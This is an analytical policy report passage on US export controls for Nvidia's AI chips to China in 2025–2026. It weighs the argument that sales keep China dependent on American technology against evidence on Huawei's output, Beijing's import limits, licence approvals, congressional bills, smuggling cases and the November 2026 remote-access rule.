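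Critics worried more about the incentives the arrangement would create. Harrell warned of "perverse budgetary incentives" for agencies to approve harmful sales because they wanted the cash. Under the tariff, the Treasury earns nothing from a sale that BIS refuses, so every refusal visibly costs the government revenue. Companies may also come to expect that they can pay to have a control removed. Bessent encouraged that expectation two days after Trump confirmed the first deal, calling the deal "the model and the beta test" and asking, "why not expand it?" Cameron reported that by December 2026 Trump was publicly considering a government stake in Nvidia. As a shareholder, the government would gain from the company's chip sales everywhere, including those that BIS has to review.

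The incentive could have little effect in 2026 because Nvidia sold so little in China. Teter said the company shipped relatively few H200s there before shipments stopped. In August, Nvidia forecast $108 billion of revenue for the next quarter and assumed that none of it would come from selling data-centre processors to China.

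## Whether selling chips to China serves American security

Officials defended the sales of both the H20 and the H200 by arguing that they would keep China dependent on American technology. David Sacks wanted to take market share from Huawei, Howard Lutnick wanted Chinese developers to rely on American technology, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made much the same case. If they were right, the sales served the country as well as Nvidia, and the company's lobbying matters less. The argument rests on claims about Chinese developers, Huawei and the Chinese government, and events since July 2025 have tested most of those claims.

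### The case for selling

The argument for selling chips to China is strongest on software. Developers program Nvidia's chips with CUDA, a set of tools the company has built over almost two decades. A Chinese laboratory that switches to Huawei has to rewrite and retest much of its code, using tools that fail more often. Huawei's tools are worse partly because fewer people use them. If Washington cuts off Nvidia's chips, China's best programmers will have to work with Huawei's tools, and they will find the faults and write the missing software. A few years later, Huawei could have a system good enough to sell in Brazil or Indonesia. Selling China good Nvidia chips keeps those programmers improving Nvidia's software instead.

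Supporters also expect the money from chip sales to help American security. *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, argues that the sales divert funds from Chinese competitors to American companies, which can spend them on the next generation of chips. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* recommends selling chips that are highly capable but not the best, so that Chinese companies have less reason to pay for domestic development and the United States keeps its lead. Washington would also gain leverage, because cutting off the supply would hurt Chinese companies that depend on Nvidia's chips.

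Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market "is a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Someone who agrees with him can accept that the sales help Chinese AI in the short run, because the benefit to the United States is supposed to come later, when most of the world's developers are still building on American hardware.

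For this to work, several things have to be true:

| Claim | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Chinese developers stay with Nvidia if they can buy its chips, and leave if they can't | They keep using Nvidia's chips under a ban, or leave while sales are legal |
| Each Nvidia chip sold costs Huawei a sale | Huawei sells everything it can make |
| Losing sales slows Huawei's progress | Huawei lacks machines or parts, not money, or the state makes up the lost income |
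| Beijing lets its companies buy | Beijing restricts imports |
| Washington can turn dependence into influence | Threats to stop the supply win nothing, or lead Beijing to buy less |
| The long-term gain outweighs the computing power that China receives | The sales add a lot of computing power and barely slow Huawei |

### The case against

Critics reply that chips are the one thing China's AI industry badly lacks. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire judged China equal to or ahead of the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity, but far behind in computing power. McGuire worked on technology policy in the State Department and on Biden's National Security Council, so he was partly defending controls he had helped to run.

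A chip is useful to China as soon as it is installed, whereas any benefit to the United States from Chinese dependence on American chips takes years to appear. Developers need chips for much more than training one large model. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that OpenAI used most of its computing power in 2024 for research, and that an advantage in chips compounds because better products bring in revenue that pays for more research. It considered the number of H200-class chips sold to be decisive, since a few hundred thousand would matter much less than several million.

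Chinese sources describe the same shortage. McGuire reported that DeepSeek has repeatedly called access to computing power its greatest constraint, including in a December 2025 technical paper. ETO's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, which covers the debate inside China, cites an admission in a July 2025 interview in the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, that the Nvidia chip then available to China could not meet the needs of training trillion-parameter models. (ETO calls this chip the H200, but the interview almost certainly concerned the H20, since Washington did not allow H200 sales until December.) DeepSeek has an interest in complaining because it wants more chips, but a party newspaper has little reason to publicize a national weakness.

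China's shortage of AI chips undermines the claim that Nvidia's sales hurt Huawei. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that Chinese companies want 3 million chips in a year and Huawei can make 1 million. If Nvidia sells them 1 million, Huawei still sells its whole output, and China gets twice as many new chips as it would have had. Nvidia starts taking customers from Huawei only after selling 2 million. By then, China has three times as many new chips as it could have made, and the shortage that US export controls were meant to create is over. Smaller sales could still push down Huawei's prices and keep programmers on Nvidia's software.

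Huawei also seems to be limited mainly by equipment and parts. American and allied restrictions on chipmaking equipment have kept SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, on a production process that Nvidia last used in 2020, for the A100. McGuire cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Huawei could have up to 1.5 million AI processors made in 2025 but could finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips, because it lacked the high-speed memory they need. Extra income cannot quickly fix these shortages, because foreign suppliers may not sell the equipment or memory.

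Critics also doubt that Beijing would relax its efforts to develop domestic chips if Nvidia's were freely available. The Chinese government set up its main chip investment fund in 2014, eight years before the first AI chip controls. The Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) predicted that Beijing would keep using subsidies and purchasing rules to guarantee Huawei a market, whatever Washington did. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* favours keeping the export controls but concedes that they can only slow Huawei and SMIC, not stop them.

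### How much computing power the sales would add

Estimates of how many AI chips Huawei makes vary widely. Kessler put the 2025 total at no more than 200,000. McGuire's middle estimate for that year, based on the highest public projections, was 400,000, and his deliberately generous estimate was 800,000. His middle estimate for 2026 was a million. He pointed out that TSMC had illicitly made nearly 3 million processors for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, so nobody outside Huawei knows how many of its finished chips China made itself.

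The table below expresses quantities of American chips as equivalent numbers of Ascend 910Cs, the best chip Huawei had in 2025. An H200 calculates 32% faster than a 910C, according to the Institute for Progress. The H20 row is based on the $8 billion of sales that Nvidia expected to lose in one quarter after the April 2025 ban, at an assumed price of $12,000 a chip. The last two rows are estimates by the Institute for Progress and McGuire, made before anyone knew how Beijing would respond. The table counts all the approved chips as H200s, although some are AMD MI325Xs, which are faster.

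| Chips | Number | Same calculating speed in Ascend 910Cs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Huawei's 2025 output, Kessler's ceiling | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Huawei's 2025 output, middle estimate | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| Huawei's 2025 output, generous estimate | 800,000 | 800,000 |
| Huawei's 2026 output, middle estimate | 1 million | Under 1 million |
| H20s, one quarter's lost sales | 670,000 | 130,000 |
| H200-class chips BIS approved by May 2026 | 880,000 | 1.2 million |
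| H200s China might buy in a year without limits | 2 million | 2.6 million |
| H200s in McGuire's scenario for 2026 | 3 million | 4.0 million |

The figure for Huawei in 2026 is under 1 million because McGuire expected half the chips to be a newer Ascend that calculates more slowly than the 910C. The table probably understates the American chips' advantage. On paper, a 910C has 76% of the speed of an H100 or H200, but DeepSeek's researchers found that in practice it performed only 60% as well as an H100.

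Memory speed matters more than calculating speed for running finished models. The H20 looks almost harmless by calculating speed, but by memory speed the same 670,000 H20s would have matched about 840,000 910Cs, more than four times the most Kessler expected Huawei to make in the whole year. Lutnick called the H20 America's "fourth best" chip, but that ranking is a poor guide to what it would add in China.

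McGuire calculated that selling China 3 million H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power that year than it could otherwise make in a year until 2028 or 2029. Assuming that Nvidia would make 6.75 million AI chips in 2026, he estimated that the sales would have taken about 9% of the computing power Nvidia produced.

The Institute for Progress estimated that, with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would acquire 21 to 49 times as much new AI computing power as China in 2026. The higher figure assumes that American developers make full use of their newest chips' ability to calculate with very short, 4-bit numbers. Unlimited H200 sales would cut the advantage to between 1.2 (1.3 in another passage) and 6.7 times, depending on Chinese demand and the use of 4-bit numbers.

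Part of that fall comes from smuggling rather than legal sales, because the institute assumed some smuggling of Blackwell chips in the H200 scenarios but none in the baseline. The institute also counted only chips made in 2026, although each country has a large stock from earlier years. Still, the direction of the result is hard to dispute, because China's own output is so small that even moderate imports would multiply its supply.

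### How Beijing responded

Neither side predicted Beijing's response well. After Washington allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the chip, then barred the largest ones from doing so. Nvidia sold only about $60 million of H20s under its new licences. The Institute for Progress expected the H200 to fare better because China had nothing to match it, but Beijing restricted that chip too.

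*High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race* took the H20 ban as a strong sign that China trusted its own chips, citing a DeepSeek model trained on 1,000 Huawei chips. That is a small number, and later prices suggest that Chinese companies were still very short of chips. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on China's unofficial market, about three times the price a year earlier, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Servers with Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan.

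McGuire thought China's refusal of the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips. This fit the facts when he wrote, just after Trump had offered the H200, but it fits them less well now, because Beijing let in almost no H200s over the next seven months. Beijing may have been holding out for Blackwell, but if so, it gave up a great deal of computing power while it waited.

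Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown researcher quoted by Technopolis News, has a more convincing explanation. He says Beijing wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, even though Nvidia's are better, so that the domestic industry grows. Officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek in July 2026 that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training, according to AsiaOne, which cited The Information. The total might stay below 200,000, and Beijing wanted companies to use Chinese chips first for running models. On those terms, China would get American chips for training, the work Huawei's chips do worst, while Huawei would keep a protected market for the rest.

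### Licences, deliveries and the halt

Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked to send 3.4 million AI chips to China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reported that Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, thought the approval of about one chip in four showed that officials weren't granting applications automatically.

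The rate is weak evidence of careful screening. The Institute for Progress's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated in March that the January rule could permit exports of up to a million chips. If that estimate is right, BIS approved nearly 90% of the maximum within a few months, and it had to reject most of the 3.4 million chips requested regardless of what it thought of the buyers. Several applications may also have covered the same chips.

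The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of companies it considers linked to China's military, and together they account for 31% of the approved chips. McGuire called the share "astonishing" and doubted that Commerce had done a serious security review, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). The records cover approvals, not deliveries, although McGuire spoke of chips "sent to China".

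Timing weakens his criticism somewhat. Inquisitr, citing Bloomberg Law, reported that some of the buyers joined the list only after BIS had approved their licences. But Tencent, by far the largest of the four, had been on it since January 2025. The list mainly restricts the Pentagon's own purchasing and does not ban exports, so Commerce could lawfully approve these buyers. The dependence argument practically required approval, because a policy meant to keep China's leading AI developers on American technology would achieve little without Tencent and Alibaba, which are also the companies whose ties to the state most worry the Pentagon.

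Deliveries were slow to start. Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July 2026 that there had been "very few" shipments of H200s and equivalent chips and called the quantity "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Nvidia's first H200 sales to China brought in less than 1% of its $89 billion of data-centre revenue in the quarter that ended on 26 July (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*). In August Beijing began licensing imports case by case, and buyers had to keep most of their chips outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

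Sales then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Sales over the two quarters totaled at most $3.3 billion, enough for about 110,000 H200s at an assumed $30,000 each. That is an eighth of what BIS had approved. Those chips would have the computing power of about 145,000 Ascend 910Cs, or roughly a seventh of McGuire's middle estimate for Huawei's output in 2026.

In early November, two people familiar with the matter gave Reuters a much larger number. They said about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong waiting for Beijing to let them into the mainland, while several major internet companies had received about 10,000 each. That figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, since 600,000 chips would have cost around $18 billion. It would also exceed the nearly 580,000 H200s that BIS had licensed by May, and American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China. The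 sources may have counted chips that buyers had reserved, or Nvidia may have shipped chips that it had not yet counted as sold. If the figure is right, those chips could add to China's computing power as soon as Beijing let them in.

On 17 November, Colette Kress, who had become Nvidia's interim chief executive when Huang resigned the week before, told investors that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China and had no current plans to ship more. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

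Beijing's import limits are one likely reason Nvidia stopped selling AI chips to China. American politics is another, because BIS had released its rule on remote access only a day or two earlier. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes Nvidia's new chairman, Harvey Jones, as saying that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace". Nvidia could also afford to stop, since the $2.4 billion was about 2% of the revenue it had forecast for the quarter.

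### How well the argument has held up

The claim that Beijing would let its companies buy American chips has proved wrong so far. This claim matters more than the others because a government that controls imports can decide how dependent to become. Beijing let in small numbers of the chips it most needed and kept the rest of the market for Huawei, so Washington did not gain many new customers or much leverage over existing ones.

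Supporters of sales can fairly answer that this was not a fair test. By the time Washington offered the H200, it had banned the H20 and then allowed its sale again in exchange for minerals, and Lutnick had said on television that he wanted Chinese developers addicted to American technology. Any government would hesitate to rely on such a supplier. Steady sales since 2022 might have kept Chinese companies buying and Beijing relaxed, but that doesn't help the case for selling now, since Washington cannot easily restore that trust. The same history limits Washington's leverage, because each threat to stop the supply gives Beijing another reason to replace American chips.

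More evidence supports the idea that Chinese developers prefer Nvidia. They pay high prices for its chips on the unofficial market. AsiaOne reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a weaker Nvidia graphics card that the controls allow, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. Technopolis News reported that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on banned Blackwell chips, possibly in data centres abroad, but it did not say what the signs were.

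Chinese developers' preference for Nvidia counts against the argument that selling them chips keeps them dependent on American technology, since they stayed with Nvidia through four years of controls. They could do so partly because they still had access to some restricted chips and partly because weaker chips remained legal. If those chips were enough to keep them on Nvidia's software, selling them H200s would do little to increase their dependence.

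There is almost no evidence that sales to China slow Huawei. Nvidia sold China very few advanced chips in the year after July 2025, so the effect of large sales is untested. McGuire's evidence on chipmaking machines and memory suggests that large sales would do little to slow Huawei for several years. The longer-term effect is less clear. If China learns to make its own chipmaking equipment, Huawei's income and the quality of its software could start to matter a great deal, and Huang's warning should be taken most seriously in that case.

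Nvidia also did not need Chinese revenue to pay for its research. It had $89 billion of data-centre revenue in a quarter, so it was more likely to run short of factory capacity than of money.

The critics' record is mixed too. Their account of the shortage and of Beijing's determination has held up well, but they overestimated how many chips China would take, so the H200 policy has done less damage than they feared. American officials deserve part of the credit because their volume limit ruled out selling 3 million chips. But they still approved enough chips to match a year of Huawei's production, and Beijing was mostly responsible for keeping those out.

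### A security reason or a commercial one

The dependence argument is a real security argument about which country's technology the world will rely on, and someone with no stake in Nvidia could believe it. ITIF, for example, applied it even where that was inconvenient for the administration, supporting the H200 sales but opposing the 25% fee because it would undermine those sales. Huang was still defending sales to China under oath after he had resigned, which suggests that he believes the argument, although he presumably still owns a large stake in Nvidia.

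The administration has applied the argument much less consistently, most clearly in its treatment of remote access. If the aim is to keep Chinese developers dependent, renting them chips abroad works better than selling them. A Chinese company that rents Nvidia processors in Malaysia uses the same software and gives Huawei no business. Washington can also have the operator cut the company off within hours, whereas an H200 in Shenzhen keeps working for years. Yet in November 2026 the government restricted the rentals, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions. One explanation is that different departments made the decisions, as the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the BIS rule on rentals. Rentals also gave Chinese companies access to Blackwell chips, which officials had good reason to prevent. But an administration guided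 mainly by the dependence argument would have tried to supervise the rentals before restricting them.

Nvidia's security and commercial reasons for selling are the same in practice, because both support every sale it has sought. In the administration, some officials, such as Sacks, probably believed the dependence argument sincerely, while others who wanted a trade deal or a payment probably used it as a convenient justification. It gave all of them a security reason to approve sales they favoured on other grounds.

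The restriction on rentals may test Huang's prediction better than the H200 sales did. If he is right, Chinese laboratories that lose access to Nvidia's chips abroad will switch to Huawei's within a few years and improve Huawei's software. If they fall behind or keep finding ways to use Nvidia's chips, the case for selling to them will be even weaker.

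## How Congress and security officials pushed back

BIS restricted rentals in November 2026 after 18 months in which the administration had mostly loosened controls on AI chips. Members of Congress from both parties and some of the administration's own security officials had opposed much of that loosening. As of mid-November 2026, none of the main chip bills from the critics in Congress had become law, and these critics had achieved more through investigations and disclosure.

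Congress can overrule any BIS decision by passing a law, but the president must sign it or two-thirds of each chamber must vote to override a veto. Supporters of tighter controls therefore tried to attach their bills to the annual defence authorisation act, which presidents almost always sign. Committees can hold hearings and interview witnesses without the president's agreement, and under the Export Control Reform Act they can obtain licence records that BIS keeps from the public.

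### American buyers first

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, led the GAIN AI Act in 2025, and Elizabeth Warren was a Democratic sponsor. The act would have required companies to certify that they had offered advanced AI chips to American customers before exporting the chips to China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The Senate included the measure in its defence bill, which passed 77–20 that October. Nvidia opposed it, saying the company never deprived American customers to serve foreign ones, and White House officials urged Congress to drop it. Negotiators left it out of the final text, which they released the day before President Trump announced the H200 sales.

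Amazon and Microsoft backed the bill, and its design fits their interest in getting more chips better than it fits a security motive. It would have blocked exports while chips were scarce and allowed them once American buyers had enough, even though a chip is just as useful to China's armed forces when supply is plentiful. Some senators probably saw it as the only bill that could both pass and stop the sales. In January 2026, BIS adopted a weaker version, requiring H200 exporters to certify that their sales would not delay American orders.

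### Checking where the chips are

Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, introduced the Chip Security Act in the House in May 2025. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, sponsored the Senate version, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorsed the bill. The bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location checks on exported AI chips, Legis1 reported. The Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* adds that chipmakers would have to report signs of diversion and the department would have to study further safeguards.

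One way to check a chip's location is to time its replies to a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 800 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 400 kilometres away. It could be in Kuala Lumpur, but not in southern China, which is about 2,500 kilometres from Singapore and where a reply would take at least 25 milliseconds. Network delays can only make a chip look farther away than it is, so to make a distant chip look near, a smuggler would have to extract its secret key and have another machine answer in its place.

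A location check cannot show who is using a chip. A chip in Malaysia would pass even if a company in Beijing were renting it.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026. The vote was 42–0 according to *Bipartisan Huizenga Legislation to Curb AI Chip Smuggling Passes Committee*, from Rep. Bill Huizenga's office, but Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote. A week earlier, prosecutors had indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers.

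The administration had not fought this bill. In a statement published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Huizenga said the bill supported the president's AI Action Plan and had benefited from the administration's technical help and from industry feedback. In June, a group of companies that track shipments of sensitive technology endorsed the bill, Perlo (2026) reported in *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. These companies know the smuggling problem well, but they also sell tracking, so their endorsement is weak evidence that the checks are worth their cost.

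Nvidia had a commercial reason to be wary of location checks, which were meant to prevent smuggling but could also make Chinese buyers less willing to buy its chips legally. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned the company to explain whether its H20 chip contained tracking features or back doors, citing American lawmakers' calls for location checks. Nvidia denied that its chips had either.

### Reviewing chip sales like arms sales

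Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act on 19 December 2025, eleven days after the H200 announcement. In the committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance* (2025), he said Congress should oversee sales of advanced AI chips to adversaries "just as it does with arms sales". The bill would give committees in both chambers 30 days to review a licence and allow Congress to vote to block it.

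The arms-sales model gives Congress little power to block sales. To stop an arms sale, Congress normally has to pass a resolution that the president can veto, and it has never blocked a sale that way. In 2019 it passed three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the UAE, but Trump vetoed them and the Senate failed to override him. Review would still force officials to disclose a chip sale before the chips shipped, and an exporter might drop a buyer it did not want to defend in public.

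On 21 January 2026 the committee approved the bill 42–2, with one member voting present, although the proposal had a prominent opponent in the White House (Roll Call, 2026). The two votes against came from Republicans Rich McCormick and Andy Barr, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026), which also reported that the bill had angered Trump's supporters, who thought it undermined his authority. Members had added a two-year ban on selling Blackwell chips to China. Leading Democrats on the committee supported the bill after that change (Office of Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove, *Mast bill to expand chips oversight advances in House*, 2026).

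Mast made a military case for the AI Overwatch Act. He said companies such as Nvidia were asking to sell "millions of advanced AI chips" to Chinese military companies like Alibaba and Tencent, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026). The bill would also have written security conditions from the January H200 rule into law and sped up AI exports to allies, so it did not simply reject the administration's policy. Lawfare described it as a bipartisan attempt to put guardrails on the policy of selling to China.

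The White House probably minded this bill more than the Chip Security Act because it would have limited the president's discretion. The Chip Security Act's location checks would burden chipmakers but still let the president decide which sales to allow and what to ask for in return.

| Bill | What it would do | Main sponsors | Progress by mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Offer chips to American buyers first | Banks, Warren | Passed the Senate in the 2025 defence bill; negotiators dropped it |
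| Chip Security Act | Require location checks and reports of diversion | Huizenga, Foster, Cotton | House committee approved it without opposition |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Let Congress review and block chip sales | Mast | House committee approved it 42–2 |
| MATCH Act | Press allies to match US limits on chipmaking equipment | | House committee approved it |
| Remote access bill | Extend export controls to rented computing power | Lawler | Passed the House |

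In July, the Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) shared a report that the Senate's next defence bill would include the AI OVERWATCH, MATCH and Chip Security Acts. Four months later, all three were still proposals before the Senate, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The lopsided committee votes show broad concern about chip sales, but a member takes little political risk by voting in committee if the bill never reaches the president.

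### Smuggling cases

On 8 December 2025, the day Trump announced the H200 sales, the Justice Department announced charges and a guilty plea in a smuggling case called Operation Gatekeeper. Prosecutors in Texas said a network had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips, some to China, between October 2024 and May 2025. Workers at American warehouses had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. The US attorney called the chips integral to modern military uses.

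The president and the prosecutors were not strictly in conflict, because smuggling evades the checks on buyers that a licence imposes. Still, their same-day announcements weaken any claim that the H200 itself raised no security concern. The timing is poor evidence of a dispute inside the government, since the plea dated from October and prosecutors could hardly have planned their announcement around Trump's.

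Megaspeed offered computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia. It was important because a company that buys chips openly and says they will stay in the region can acquire far more than the few thousand a smuggler can move with false labels. According to Johnson, Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman who used to lead Megaspeed, reportedly helped broker $12 billion of deals with Nvidia, 75 times the value of the chips in the Texas case. Nobody has established how many of Megaspeed's chips reached China.

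The Commerce and Justice Departments said in a joint statement published by ABC News that Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and in May 2025 asked Nvidia for records of its sales. They said Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June. According to the departments, American agents and Singaporean police also inspected Megaspeed's sites and interviewed Alice Huang, after which the Justice Department took the lead in a criminal inquiry. Singapore's government has separately confirmed investigating possible false declarations about servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia.

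The June 2025 date matters for the later dispute over whether Lutnick had stalled restrictions. If Nvidia had already stopped selling to Megaspeed, blacklisting the company in 2026 would have cost Nvidia few direct sales, which weakens the argument that the delay was meant to protect those sales. But a blacklisting would also have applied to other suppliers and warned similar companies, and it might have embarrassed Nvidia.

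### What Huang said about diversion

In May 2025, Huang told reporters in Taiwan that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion." He pointed out that Nvidia's largest systems weighed nearly two tons, so nobody could carry one off in a backpack. That weight makes theft difficult, but it doesn't prevent diversion through false paperwork, since an ordinary freight company can deliver a two-ton system to the wrong country.

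Commerce asked Nvidia for the Megaspeed records that same month. Huang may not have known of the request, and the request did not prove diversion. But Nvidia had some reason for doubt, and within weeks it had enough reason to stop selling to the customer.

Under oath on 1 December 2026, he no longer denied smuggling and called it a "complex problem". Investigators repeatedly asked whether he stood by his earlier statement, but according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee majority's summary, he would not answer and pointed instead to Nvidia's "strong" compliance procedures. He could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks it had made or why it had stopped. He said Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, was responsible for those checks. The chief executive of a company that size may well leave customer checks to others, but if he did, his flat denial in 2025 deserved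 less weight than officials and investors may have given it.

### The November 2026 rule

The Megaspeed case also exposed a gap in the export rules, separate from smuggling. If Megaspeed kept its chips in Malaysia and rented them to a Chinese laboratory, the rental was legal. BIS had advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

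Selling chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary already required a licence, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) reminded exporters on 31 May 2026. Greenberg Traurig (2026) traced the requirement to November 2023 and said it had never lapsed. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, by contrast, reported that Commerce had created an opening in May 2025, when it stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, and that it was unclear how many chips had gone through. Both accounts can be true, because the requirement remained in force but exporters could have read the broad promise of non-enforcement as covering it. BIS took a year to correct that reading. Data centres could keep using the chips they had already received.

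In November the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted the rentals without declaring them exports. It required a licence for chips that a data centre would use to serve Chinese companies above the limit of 12 million TPP. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also requires a licence if a data centre takes on such customers later. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS counts data centres that share work over a network as one, so companies cannot avoid the limit by splitting the work between linked buildings.

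The limit is far below what a developer needs to train a leading model. Running at 40% of their advertised speed, 760 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold at which the AI Diffusion Rule would have begun to control a model. A Chinese company could still rent from several unconnected data centres, but it would have trouble combining them for one large training run.

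BIS also required licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, saying that chips sent there were more likely than usual to be diverted. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) criticised BIS for not publishing evidence for each country. Malaysia and Singapore are obvious choices after Megaspeed, but Brazil is harder to explain without such evidence.

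The rule has several exceptions and concessions:

- Companies headquartered in the United States need no licence for the five countries if the exporter reports the shipments.
- Data centres may run commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts for social media users, for Chinese companies without a licence.
- BIS will review applications to serve other Chinese customers case by case, not under a presumption of denial.

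An official concerned with security could defend all of these provisions because American operators are easier to supervise and a system that recommends products poses little military threat. The provisions also protect the business of American cloud companies and spare Chinese internet companies some disruption. It will be difficult to tell a recommender system from other AI work, since the same chips can do both.

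BIS also warned that countries tolerating evasion could face consequences, including restrictions on their exports to the United States. This warning is better evidence of a security motive than the general language in the preamble, because the administration was threatening trade restrictions to enforce chip controls. In 2025 it had done the reverse, using chip controls to win trade concessions from China.

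John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). He said China had been exploiting such loopholes for years.

### Who wrote the rule

BIS said in the press release that the rule had been "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies often consult one another on export rules, but the issuing bureau seldom announces that someone else wrote the rule.

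The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had suggested that the rule could help Commerce answer its critics. If that was the aim, it was strange to credit other departments. Commerce officials may have wanted companies to complain elsewhere, or the White House may have wanted to show that Bessent had won his argument with Lutnick. Either way, the statement is good evidence that Commerce was not the driving force, because it reflects badly on the department that published it. Lutnick still had to make the formal finding about the five countries because Congress gave his office power over export controls.

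### Resignation, rule, records and return

In July 2025, Nvidia said the Trump administration had assured it that it would receive licenses to resume selling H20 chips to China. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, objected in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Later that month, a group of national security experts and former officials, including former deputy national security adviser Matt Pottinger, urged the administration to reverse its decision. In October, the Senate passed a defense bill that included the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chipmakers to give US buyers priority over buyers in China and other countries of concern. Congress left the measure out of the final bill in December.

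| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 11 November | Huang resigns as Nvidia's chief executive |
| 15–16 November | BIS announces the rule and files it for publication |
| 17 November | Nvidia's chairman says the board does not intend to bring Huang back |
| 19 November | The rule takes effect; Mast publishes the licence records |
| 23 November | Nvidia's board reinstates Huang |
| 1–2 December | Huang and Teter testify to House investigators |

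The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) called Mast's release of the records the most detailed in the history of the Export Control Reform Act. The committee said the records showed how many chips were requested and approved, and that Nvidia had asked to rely on "possible chip-smuggling fronts" for some sales. That phrase is the committee's and expresses a suspicion rather than a finding.

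The release informed the public more than any of the bills had. Outsiders could finally compare named buyers with the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Notably, a Republican chairman had done this to a Republican administration. But the applications dated from December 2025 to May 2026, and Mast had been talking about Nvidia's requests since January. If he had published earlier, Congress could have debated the sales while BIS was still approving them.

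Nvidia's board voted unanimously to bring Huang back. Nvidia said input from "senior levels of the United States government" had made the board confident that his return posed no national security risk. Trump said he had convinced the board. He called Huang a "national treasure" and said the country needed him for the success of Nvidia and the American economy. Nolan reported that Nvidia's shares rose by about a third that day and the S&P 500 by 5%, so the president had reasons to want Huang back well beyond one company's profits.

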